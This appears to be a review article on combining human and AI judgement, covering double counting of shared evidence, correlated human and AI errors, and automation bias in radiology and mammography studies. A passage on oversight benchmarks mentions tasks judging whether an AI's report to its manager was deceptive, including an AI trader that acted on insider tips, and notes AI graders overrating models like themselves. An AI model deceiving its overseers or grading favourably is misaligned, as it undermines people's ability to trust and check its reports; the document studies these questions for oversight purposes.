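|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | AI below 1.55 | AI above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | AI below 0.68 | AI from 0.68 to 1.10 | AI above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | AI below 1 | never | AI above 1 |

When the overlap is less than a half, even a very weak AI helps, because most of its evidence is new to the person. Above a half, a weak AI does harm, and the AI helps only if it is good enough for its new evidence to make up for the double counting. Above 0.75, under these assumptions, complementarity is impossible, because any AI good enough to help the person is already better than the two together.

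Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, AI alone will eventually be the most accurate option. This follows in their model because the person double-counts the evidence she shares with the AI. Someone who used the advice perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone, however good the AI became. Amin and colleagues suggest that training, or an interface that separates new information in the advice from what the person already has, would extend the range in which the team does best.

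### A better AI and a worse decision

Suppose a doctor gives each piece of evidence positive points if it favours pneumonia and negative points if it counts against it. Points from independent pieces of evidence can be added. An opacity on the X-ray counts 2 points in favour, and the absence of fever and cough counts 3 points against. Her total is −1, so she decides that the patient doesn't have pneumonia. An AI that has only the X-ray then reports +2 because of the opacity. She has already counted the opacity, so the correct total is still −1. But if she adds the AI's 2 points to her own total, she gets +1 and diagnoses pneumonia.

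A worse AI might have recognised only part of the opacity and reported +0.5. She would then have ended at −0.5 and kept to the decision that the evidence supports. With the better AI, she makes the wrong decision because she counts more of the shared evidence twice.

The same thing happens on average in the model of Kong and colleagues, where the points are logarithms of likelihood ratios. For example, a person might be right 76.0% of the time alone and completely neglect an overlap of 0.9. With an AI that is right 59% of the time, she is right 75.4% of the time. If the AI improves to 65%, her accuracy falls to 75.1%. As the AI improves further, her accuracy starts to recover, and it is back at 76.0% once the AI is right about 74% of the time.

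The harm in this example is less than one percentage point, and in this model it occurs only when the AI is less accurate than the person. In the estimation model, even an equally good AI caused harm at the same overlap. Double counting makes people too sure of the evidence, so they move too far from what was known beforehand. That makes an estimate worse, but it doesn't change a yes-or-no decision if both answers were equally likely at the start.

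Distrust can limit the harm from double counting. If the doctor had given the better AI's report a quarter of its full weight, she would have added 0.5 points instead of 2 and again ended at −0.5. She would still have mistaken the report for new evidence, but the error would have mattered less.

Kong and colleagues represent trust as a number by which the person multiplies the AI's evidence, where 1 gives it full weight. At an overlap of 0.9, a person with full trust benefits only from an AI whose evidence is at least 0.80 times as informative as her own. With half trust, 0.60 is enough. But she then also discounts the AI's new evidence. At an overlap of 0.5, the AI alone starts to outperform a team with full trust when its evidence is 1.62 times as informative as the person's, and a team with half trust when it is 1.41 times as informative. Lower trust therefore protects people from a weak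 AI that mostly repeats what they know, but makes them underuse the evidence of a strong one.

### Radiologists and the shared X-ray

A radiologist and an AI that read the same X-ray share a lot of evidence, so radiology is a good place to look for double counting. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, every radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It was a separate source because the AI had used only the image.

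Of the 227 radiologists, 159 each read 60 patients' cases once, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33, from a hospital group in Vietnam, each read 60 cases in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 each read 50 cases without the AI and then read them again with it. The last two groups allowed a comparison of the same radiologist's assessments of the same patient with and without the AI.

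The researchers measured error as the distance between the probability a radiologist reported and the specialists' verdict, which was either 0 or 1. The average error was 0.22. Clinical history reduced it by 4.0%, but the AI's output made no significant difference.

That average included both gains and losses. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. The AI's output also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that the condition was absent. People who combined all their information correctly would not show such losses, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists were combining it.

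The radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's evidence about 0.26 of its full weight, compared with 0.88 for their own. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, which is known as correlation neglect.

Together, these mistakes can lead a radiologist to revise her opinion in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. She sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 40%, and the AI puts it at 25%. On its own, the AI's 25% would be a reason for concern, because it is well above 10%. If she treats it as independent evidence and gives it full weight, her estimate rises to 67%. But the AI has looked at the same shadow. If it usually gives about 35% when she gives 40%, 25% is lower than she should have expected, and she should lower her estimate. With the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would raise it to about 48%. Giving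 the AI too little weight keeps her closer to the right answer than full weight would, much as distrust does in the model of Kong and colleagues.

When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average reported higher probabilities with the AI than without it. Correct use of the AI's prediction would have lowered them. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain this by itself, because that would make the radiologists' adjustments too small but wouldn't reverse their direction.

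Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by whether a radiologist who double counts should do better or worse with the AI. The AI reduced average error by 0.095 in the cases where she should do better and increased it by 0.042 in the cases where she should do worse. Underweighting alone would predict an improvement in both groups.

This is good but indirect evidence of double counting. The researchers did not preregister their method for estimating and comparing the explanations. The method also assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything her reading has in common with the AI's. The averages cover a varied group, in which 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI.

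Lack of information about the AI is an unlikely cause. Before they started, the radiologists learned that the AI used only the X-ray, saw how well it had performed, and looked at its output for 50 example patients. Some of them received bonuses for accuracy, but these made no significant difference, and neither had higher stakes in Bonn.

People can give an AI too little weight for different reasons. In Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, compares the radiologists with fact-checkers in another experiment. The fact-checkers saw an AI's probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than the AI would have alone, and they sometimes overrode it when it was 95% confident. Their main problem was overestimating their own information, while the radiologists judged their own information about right but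 undervalued the AI's. A manager who only counted how often people overrode the AI could not distinguish these two problems.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that if radiologists use the AI as those in the study did, a hospital should give most cases either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone. If radiologists could learn to combine the AI's predictions correctly with their own judgment, the hospital should give many more cases to radiologists with the AI.

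### What the ChatBench data can and cannot show

Kong and colleagues looked for the same mistakes in ChatBench, a public dataset in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had one of two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Both are now far behind the best models. The analysis covers 2,199 answers by 315 workers, who each time answered alone first and then saw an AI response that settled on one option.

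The workers were right 61% of the time alone and 82% with an AI. With GPT-4o they were right 85% of the time, but the model alone was right 88% of the time, so these teams did not achieve complementarity. With Llama they were right 79.5% of the time and the model alone 78.7%, a difference too small to say which was more accurate.

Kong and colleagues estimate that the workers gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the weight that a perfectly rational person would. The AI's evidence was so strong that this could still produce a 21-point gain. When the ChatBench team asked the AI each question repeatedly, usually 50 times, it was either always right or always wrong on most questions. The analysis caps the evidence from an AI that is always right at 5.3 points, on the same kind of scale as in the pneumonia example. Workers who called themselves very confident were right 79% of the time, which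 is equivalent to 1.3 points. At 0.285 of its weight, the AI's 5.3 points come to 1.5, which is still enough to outweigh a very confident worker.

The low weight doesn't necessarily show distrust, because workers saw only one response from the AI, not its record on that question, and couldn't know how much weight it deserved. Moehring says in the interview with Krass that generative AI has no natural benchmark of rational use, unlike a classifier that outputs a probability. Kong and colleagues had to build one from the repeated answers, and their estimate ranges from 0.22 to 0.37 depending on where they set the cap.

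To estimate how much accuracy would improve if workers better judged when to trust the AI, they simulated a rule for cases where the worker and the AI disagreed. The rule picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The workers could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule did not use, and this apparently mattered more with the weaker model.

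The data are much less informative about double counting. Kong and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the overlap the workers allowed for, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). One method gave 0.315 and another gave 1, so the workers may have neglected most of the overlap or none of it. The first method provides evidence against complete neglect, because the model fit the data far worse with the value set to 0.

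The size of the overlap is uncertain too. Kong and colleagues' preferred method compares how people and the AI did on each question. It gives an overlap of 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. By subject, it gives about 0.20 for mathematics, 0.04 for physics and zero for moral reasoning. Their other method estimates overlap from how workers responded to the AI. It gives 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, which are much higher and reverse the order of the two models.

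If the lower figures are right, the workers had little shared evidence to count twice, and the harm from doing so would have been too small to detect. Each worker in ChatBench also saw only one AI. A better test would give the same people two AIs, one that mostly repeats what they know and one that doesn't. People who allow for overlap would give the first AI less weight than the second, while people who neglect it would weight both equally.

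## How much human and AI errors overlap in practice

The most direct way to measure overlap is to have people and an AI answer the same questions separately and count how often both are wrong. Shi and colleagues did this with 3,957 questions from eight datasets that resemble the work of checking AI systems. Participants judged, for example, whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an AI's report to its manager was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The participants were 416 online workers, who gave 35,613 judgements. Each question received three judgements without help and three with each of two kinds of AI assistance. The most common answer among the three counted as the human answer.

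Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which to believe would therefore be right on 78.0%. Both were wrong on the remaining 22.0%, but if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 13.0%. Results were similar for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, where someone who always knew whether to believe it or the people would be right on 76.6%.

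The overlap varied widely by task. The table covers seven of the datasets and only the questions that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing. Its last three columns are calculated from the accuracies they report for people, Sonnet and the perfect chooser.

| Task | People right | Sonnet right | Both wrong | Error correlation | People right when Sonnet is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the robot refuse? | 85% | 78% | 12% | 0.57 | 46% |
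| Cultural knowledge | 71% | 73% | 16% | 0.42 | 40% |
| Is the AI's message deceptive? | 47% | 47% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 40% | 49% | 39% | 0.37 | 22% |
| Facts that need a web search | 80% | 81% | 9% | 0.33 | 53% |
| Which reply did the user prefer? | 46% | 53% | 30% | 0.18 | 36% |
| When to treat groups differently | 38% | 84% | 9% | −0.06 | 44% |

(The last row rests on only 58 questions, nine of which Sonnet got wrong.)

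As with the easy and hard X-rays, the overall correlation of 0.41 partly reflects differences in difficulty, since people and Sonnet both did well on the robot tasks and badly on the puzzles. Within single tasks, the correlation was highest on the robot tasks, but people still answered correctly in 46% of the cases Sonnet got wrong, because they were good at the task. On deception, the correlation was lower, but people answered correctly in only 28% of the cases Sonnet got wrong.

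Within a task, people and Sonnet often erred in opposite directions. Excluding the longest robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. Sonnet correctly accepted 15 safe requests that people refused, while people correctly accepted only 1 that Sonnet refused. On a set of reports about insider trading, Sonnet was stricter than people. It wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that people judged correctly, while people made the same mistake on only 2 that Sonnet judged correctly.

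Human and AI errors can also be almost unrelated. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares AI models trained for the task with a panel of senior experts on 89 pitches for management research. Both were right on 24 pitches, only the AI on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on about 19.

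### What assistance and routing achieved

Shi and colleagues tested two forms of assistance. In one, Sonnet gave three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

Overall human accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without AI help to 61.7% with Sonnet's options and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But with Sonnet's options, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong in its own test. With Gemini's help, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that Gemini got wrong. Where the model was right, human accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. People with AI help were therefore far less useful for correcting the AI.

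Both forms of assistance left people free to disagree, but they seldom did. When the answer Sonnet ranked most likely was wrong and another on its list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on deception and 16% on preferred replies, although they couldn't see the ranking. On cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people had little left to contribute.

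In one case, an AI trader bought shares after receiving insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report. Three people working alone all correctly judged the report honest. Three others who saw Sonnet's options all judged the report deceptive, though they were less confident than the first three.

These comparisons between conditions do not establish what assistance causes, because Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned people at random. They also tried each form of assistance with only one model. The assistants could not search the web, whereas the models in the benchmark could on two of the datasets. This may help explain why accuracy on the web-search questions was 26 points lower among people who saw Sonnet's options. Still, if the people with assistance had just been weaker in general, they should have done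 worse on every kind of question. Instead, they did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as one would expect if they were adopting its answers.

A program can also choose between answers that people and an AI have already given, which is called routing. Shi and colleagues tested this in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources. A few combinations did improve on the better source. On the web-search questions, choosing between Sonnet and unaided people added up to 5 points.

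The rules mostly failed because confidence was a poor guide to who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 64% for people, whose confidence the researchers measured by how much the three agreed. One rule always chose Gemini over people, so it missed all 418 questions that only people got right. On 39 unsafe robot tasks where people were right, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five, which made it look certain.

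Shi and colleagues also had an AI model read each question and decide who should answer it, using patterns from an earlier study of where people beat AI. This did no better than the AI alone, perhaps because the patterns were specific to the earlier tasks.

### A second AI or a person

A second AI model is cheaper than a person, but it is more likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60, and always choosing the correct answer when either model gave it would yield 74.9% accuracy on the test questions. Pairing either model with people instead would raise that to between 78.1% and 79.1%. On seven of the eight datasets, people correctly answered more of the questions Sonnet got wrong than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall.

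Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) found a larger difference in *Can You Trust What You See?*. They asked 136 people and four AI models to tell real photographs of damaged goods, receipts and similar evidence from AI-generated ones. Correctness correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between two models, but only at 0.26 to 0.34 between a model and people. The models never called a real photograph fake, but they missed most of the harder fakes. People called 48.5% of the images from the best image generator fake, while the models detected only 5.9% of them on average, so a second model would nearly always have confirmed the first one's mistake.

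That 48.5% overstates people's ability to spot the fakes, because they also called 36% of the real photographs fake. Flipping a coin would have caught about as many of the fakes, with errors uncorrelated with anyone's. Low error correlation is therefore useful only when the adviser's answers carry some information about the case.

The reasons models resemble one another are only partly clear. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated respondents would agree more often than random choice predicts. Models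 from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more in their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they shared neither company nor architecture.

A model that grades another model will mark a wrong answer as correct if it shares that answer. Kim and colleagues found that models overrated those weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different type of AI judge.

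Buying a second model from another company may do little to reduce shared errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that repeated answers from one model were nearly identical, and that different models' errors were still substantially correlated. After an adjustment for capability and subject, there was no clear sign that models from the same family overlapped more than others on the cases a committee should reject. An organisation that wants two models to check each other would therefore do better to measure their errors on its own cases than to assume that models from different companies make different errors.

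Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, built a simulated market in which copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the weaker of the two models in ChatBench, bet on the answers to trivia questions. The copies' errors correlated at 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, while a single copy outside the market was right 70.2%. Increasing the number of copies from 5 to 40 made no clear difference. Errors correlated at 0.40 between models from four different families, which would make ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

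Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour responses that raters prefer. In one family of models, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after this training. This increase shows that copies of the same model became more consistent with each other, but it doesn't show whether models from different companies became more alike. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, which may have raised all the correlations.

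The 0.40 between model families is about the same as the 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured between models and people, but the two figures come from different questions. Shi and colleagues and Tan and colleagues each gave people and models the same questions, and found that a model's errors overlapped less with people's errors than with another model's.

### Forecasts of uncertain events

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. Each model gave the probability of "yes" for each question. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and the average correlation hardly changed when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. At that level of correlation, three models are equivalent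 to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

Part of this correlation comes from how Spiro calculates errors rather than from the models. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who know nothing and give unrelated answers scattered around 50% will both be far too low whenever the event happens and far too high whenever it doesn't. If half the events happen and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors correlate at 0.86. Asking a second model is still of little use in that case, but so is asking a person who knows no more.

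Byun and Wilder compared the errors of people and OpenAI's GPT-5 models on two sets of forecasts. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, the errors correlated at 0.96. This figure is hard to interpret because the human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice what answering 50% every time would give. On forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation was only 0.22.

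Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Between the end of October 2022 and February 2023, the crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards what the models would later predict. But the models' predictions also tended to lie in the direction of the truth, and once Spiro adjusted for the crowd's movement towards the truth, no clear influence remained. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one estimated. Metaculus users also had little reason to defer to AI, since the crowd's average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models.

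People and models may share errors without any such influence. Before ChatGPT launched, the topics on which the crowd most overestimated the chance of "yes" were largely the same ones on which the models overestimate it most (a correlation of 0.87). Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from what people had written. This is weak evidence at most, because it covers only five topics. After the launch the correlation was −0.28, a change that could easily be due to chance.

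### Missed cancers and the choice of test cases

In medicine, some of the best evidence about how human and AI errors differ comes from cancers that one found and the other missed. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, examined 26 breast cancers on which a commercial AI and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The AI missed 15 of them and radiologists missed the other 11. The cancers the AI missed were smaller, with a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those radiologists missed. Fourteen radiologists then reviewed the images and reported no visible lesion in 29% of their readings of the cancers the AI missed, compared with 16% for the others.

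Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that radiologists more often overlooked a cancer altogether, while the AI more often gave it a score too low to count as suspicious. Ten of the 11 cancers that radiologists missed came from one centre in Padua, so the pattern may be partly local. Because the researchers chose cases on which the AI and radiologists disagreed, their figures can't show how often both miss the same cancer.

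*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compares detection by AI and radiologists in 454 women who developed cancer in the second breast. Both detected 205 of the cancers on the mammogram, the AI alone detected 66, the radiologists alone detected 38, and neither detected 145. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 85. The correlation between their errors was 0.54.

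Doctors found those 145 cancers only through other examinations, such as ultrasound and MRI. If the researchers had counted only cancers detected on the mammogram, they would have excluded the 145 and calculated a correlation of −0.20 from the same readings. A hospital without the other examinations could conclude that its radiologists and its AI rarely miss the same cancer, when they often do.

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* avoids some of this problem by following up 249,402 screenings in southern Denmark for two years. The researchers set the AI's threshold so that it found as many cancers overall as the first radiologist to read each mammogram. The AI found fewer of the cancers that the screening programme had detected (1,166 against the radiologists' 1,252), but more of those that came to light only after a normal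 screening result (126 against 39). A test that used only the cancers detected at screening would have made the AI look worse than the radiologists and left out most of what it could add to their readings.

The choice of questions also affects Shi and colleagues' results. They looked for datasets on which a model scored below 70% in a trial run, and rejected some on which it scored about 96%. This is sensible for studying how people and AI can correct each other, but the share of questions that only people got right (12.7%) would be lower on easier questions. Where an AI is right 96% of the time, people can correct at most 4% of its answers, however independent their errors are.

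Mistakes in the answer key can raise the measured overlap. Suppose a person and an AI are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, but the key is wrong on 5% of them. On most of that 5%, both answer correctly and are marked wrong, so their measured errors correlate at 0.25 instead of 0. Shi and colleagues accepted keys with up to 10% errors, so some of the 22% of questions that both got "wrong" may be ones that both got right. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 AI models disagreed with the human reference answer on 38 questions in one dataset. Fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. The models may share a bias, the questions may be unusually hard, or the reference answers may be debatable.

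## How human and AI judgements influence each other

Independent errors can become correlated once one party sees the other's answer. Suppose again that a radiologist and an AI are each wrong on 20% of images, independently, so that they disagree on 32%. If she sees the AI's answers and switches to them in half of the disagreements, without being able to tell who is right, she gains as many correct answers as she loses. Her accuracy stays at 80%, so it would not reveal that her errors now overlap more with the AI's. Both are now wrong on 12% of images instead of 4%, the correlation between their errors has risen from 0 to 0.5, and she catches 40% of the AI's errors instead of 80%.

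People can also influence the AI's judgement. They often tell a chatbot what they think before they ask for its answer, and the answer then tends to move towards their opinion. This doesn't happen with an X-ray classifier, which never receives the radiologist's opinion.

### What a missing mark does

A radiologist reading a mammogram has to search the image, notice a feature and decide whether it is suspicious. Software that marks suspicious areas can affect all three steps. A wrong mark can lead her to think a harmless feature is dangerous, which researchers call an error of commission. If the software leaves a cancer unmarked, she may stop searching too soon or dismiss something she has noticed. Missing the cancer for either reason is an error of omission.

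Researchers first found omission errors in mammography almost by accident. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) wanted to estimate how often readers fail when the software fails, which they needed for models like the one by Strigini and colleagues. A British trial of the software had included too few cancers that it missed, so they assembled 60 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. The software had marked the cancer correctly on only 10 of those 30, marked the wrong places on 11 and marked nothing on 9.

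Twenty readers who used the software recalled 52% of the patients with cancer for further tests, compared with 76% in the trial. These cancers might have been harder to see than those in the trial, so the researchers showed the same mammograms to 19 other readers without the software's marks.

| Cancers | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
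| Marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all | 21% | 46% |

The cancers were hard to detect, but readers with the software did much worse than readers without it on the cancers it left unmarked. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first one's results. Readers with the software also recalled somewhat fewer healthy patients and fewer patients whose cancers it had marked correctly, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That reluctance could explain part of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers, but probably not all of it, since the gap on correctly marked cancers was only 9 points. The gap on unmarked cancers was still 21 points after the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the images.

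Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have paid less attention to images without marks and not finished searching them. Or they may have seen something ambiguous and taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless. The makers designed the software only to help people notice features, so readers who used it in this second way let it influence a judgement it wasn't built to make.

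Relying on a missing mark was reasonable, because the software put about two marks on the average case, so an image without any was unusual and more likely to be normal. In the sets of mammograms used in the earlier trial, at most a quarter of the unmarked cases were cancers. In the new set, a third were. The readers had all taken part in the earlier trial but didn't know the proportion had risen. Of the ten who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five said its marks had been more useful.

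*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a more recent eye-tracking study that avoids the problem of comparing different readers, because the same ten British breast-screening readers each interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. The median share of AI-missed cancers that they caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eye movements changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong, which suggests that wrong prompts affected where they looked as well as what they concluded. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the figures don't show how often this happens in a clinic.

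### Who gains and who loses

The British trial found no significant effect of the software on the average reader. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) showed that opposite effects could average out to this result. In the trial, 50 readers each judged 180 mammograms with and without the software. Sixty of the mammograms were from patients with cancer. The researchers measured a cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the software. They measured a reader's ability as the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of healthy patients the reader recalled.

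With the software, the 44 weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but the six strongest caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The strongest readers had caught about 40% of the difficult cancers without the software, so their rate with it was roughly 26%, below the 29% that the weaker readers caught unaided. The software had correctly marked only 4 of the 15, so it offered little help on the cancers where the best readers had the most to contribute. The missing marks may also have led them to dismiss some correct suspicions.

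This result is based on six readers and 89 unaided decisions, and the researchers drew the boundaries between groups after looking at the results. They also picked the strongest readers by their performance without the software, so some of the six may have done unusually well in those sessions by chance and would have done worse in other sessions anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the readers' ability scores were only weakly related to the share of cancers they caught.

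Experience seems to offer more protection when the AI makes a definite but wrong suggestion. Sánchez reports a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image is. The researchers chose a suggested grade for each mammogram and told the radiologists it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

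| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The difference between the columns includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm. A screening programme would also soon drop an AI that was wrong 30% of the time. Still, even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

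In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with real software. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. On half of the scans, the AI had flagged something harmless. The three least experienced radiologists rated these spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

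The least experienced radiologists also benefited most, finding 69% of the real aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it. They followed the AI more closely than their seniors did, and whether that helped depended on whether the AI was right. The AI can also change a person's decision without changing their judgement. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to order further tests on a spot the AI had flagged, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm.

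The strongest readers lost the most in one study, while the most experienced lost the least in the others. This may be because a false flag gives an expert something to check. She can look at the artery and recognise a normal loop. A missing mark doesn't direct her to anything, so her skill at judging features doesn't help unless she searches as carefully as she would have alone. However, the studies differ in their readers, images and software, so comparing them can't establish why the results differ.

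The problem also arises with human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### How far advice moves an estimate

The pull of advice is easier to measure when the answer is a number. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees that an AI puts it at 50%, and settles on 40%. She has moved half of the way. Psychologists call this fraction the weight of advice:

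weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The weight of advice is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. It is 0 if a pathologist ignores the AI and 1 if she adopts its answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues note in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) that people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average, though in one study general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved 54% of the way. If the pathologist and the AI are equally accurate and she has nothing else to go on, she does best to move half of the way. Correlation between their errors reduces what she gains from averaging the two estimates, but doesn't change how far she should move.

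In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Each time, they judged half of the images under time pressure. The AI made them more accurate overall. In a statistical model of their final answers, the AI's estimate had nearly as much weight as the expert's own earlier one, and it had more weight under time pressure than without it.

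Rosbach and colleagues interpret this nearly equal weighting as anchoring. But people making sensible use of a good adviser would also be expected to weight its advice this way, and the participants' accuracy did improve. Cases where wrong AI advice overturned a correct estimate are better evidence of harm. They occurred at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range found in earlier medical studies. Time pressure did not make them more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

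Some of these experts might have changed their answers without the AI, because people who judge the same image twice often disagree with themselves. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the British mammography trial and found that about 28% of readers' decisions on whether to recall a patient changed between readings with and without the software. They could not rule out that these changes were random. To isolate the AI's effect, an experiment would also need a control group that repeats the task without advice.

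Pathologists who were more experienced, or who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. High confidence can therefore indicate independent judgement or a lack of it, depending on whether someone reports it before or after seeing the advice.

### Does it help to answer first?

If the AI's answer anchors people's judgement, an obvious remedy is to make them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers class this as cognitive forcing, because it forces people to think about the case themselves. The hope is that they will then weigh the advice as new evidence against the reasons they already have.

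*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing AI output to 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight answered first, then saw the output and could revise their answers. The output gave the AI's confidence in each finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle.

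The triangle makes it possible to test the AI's influence, because a finding the AI rates at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one it rates at 59%, but only the 61% finding gets a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start were 24 percentage points more likely to report findings just above the threshold than findings just below it. Among those who answered before seeing the output, the gap was 11 points. This second group changed so few answers after seeing the triangles that most of its gap probably reflects other differences between the findings on either side of the threshold. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate than the full 24 points of how much the triangles influenced radiologists who saw them from the start.

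Answering first made radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The table gives their accuracy on findings that radiologists rarely disagree about, for which the researchers could be most certain of the correct answer.

| | Saw the AI's output at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

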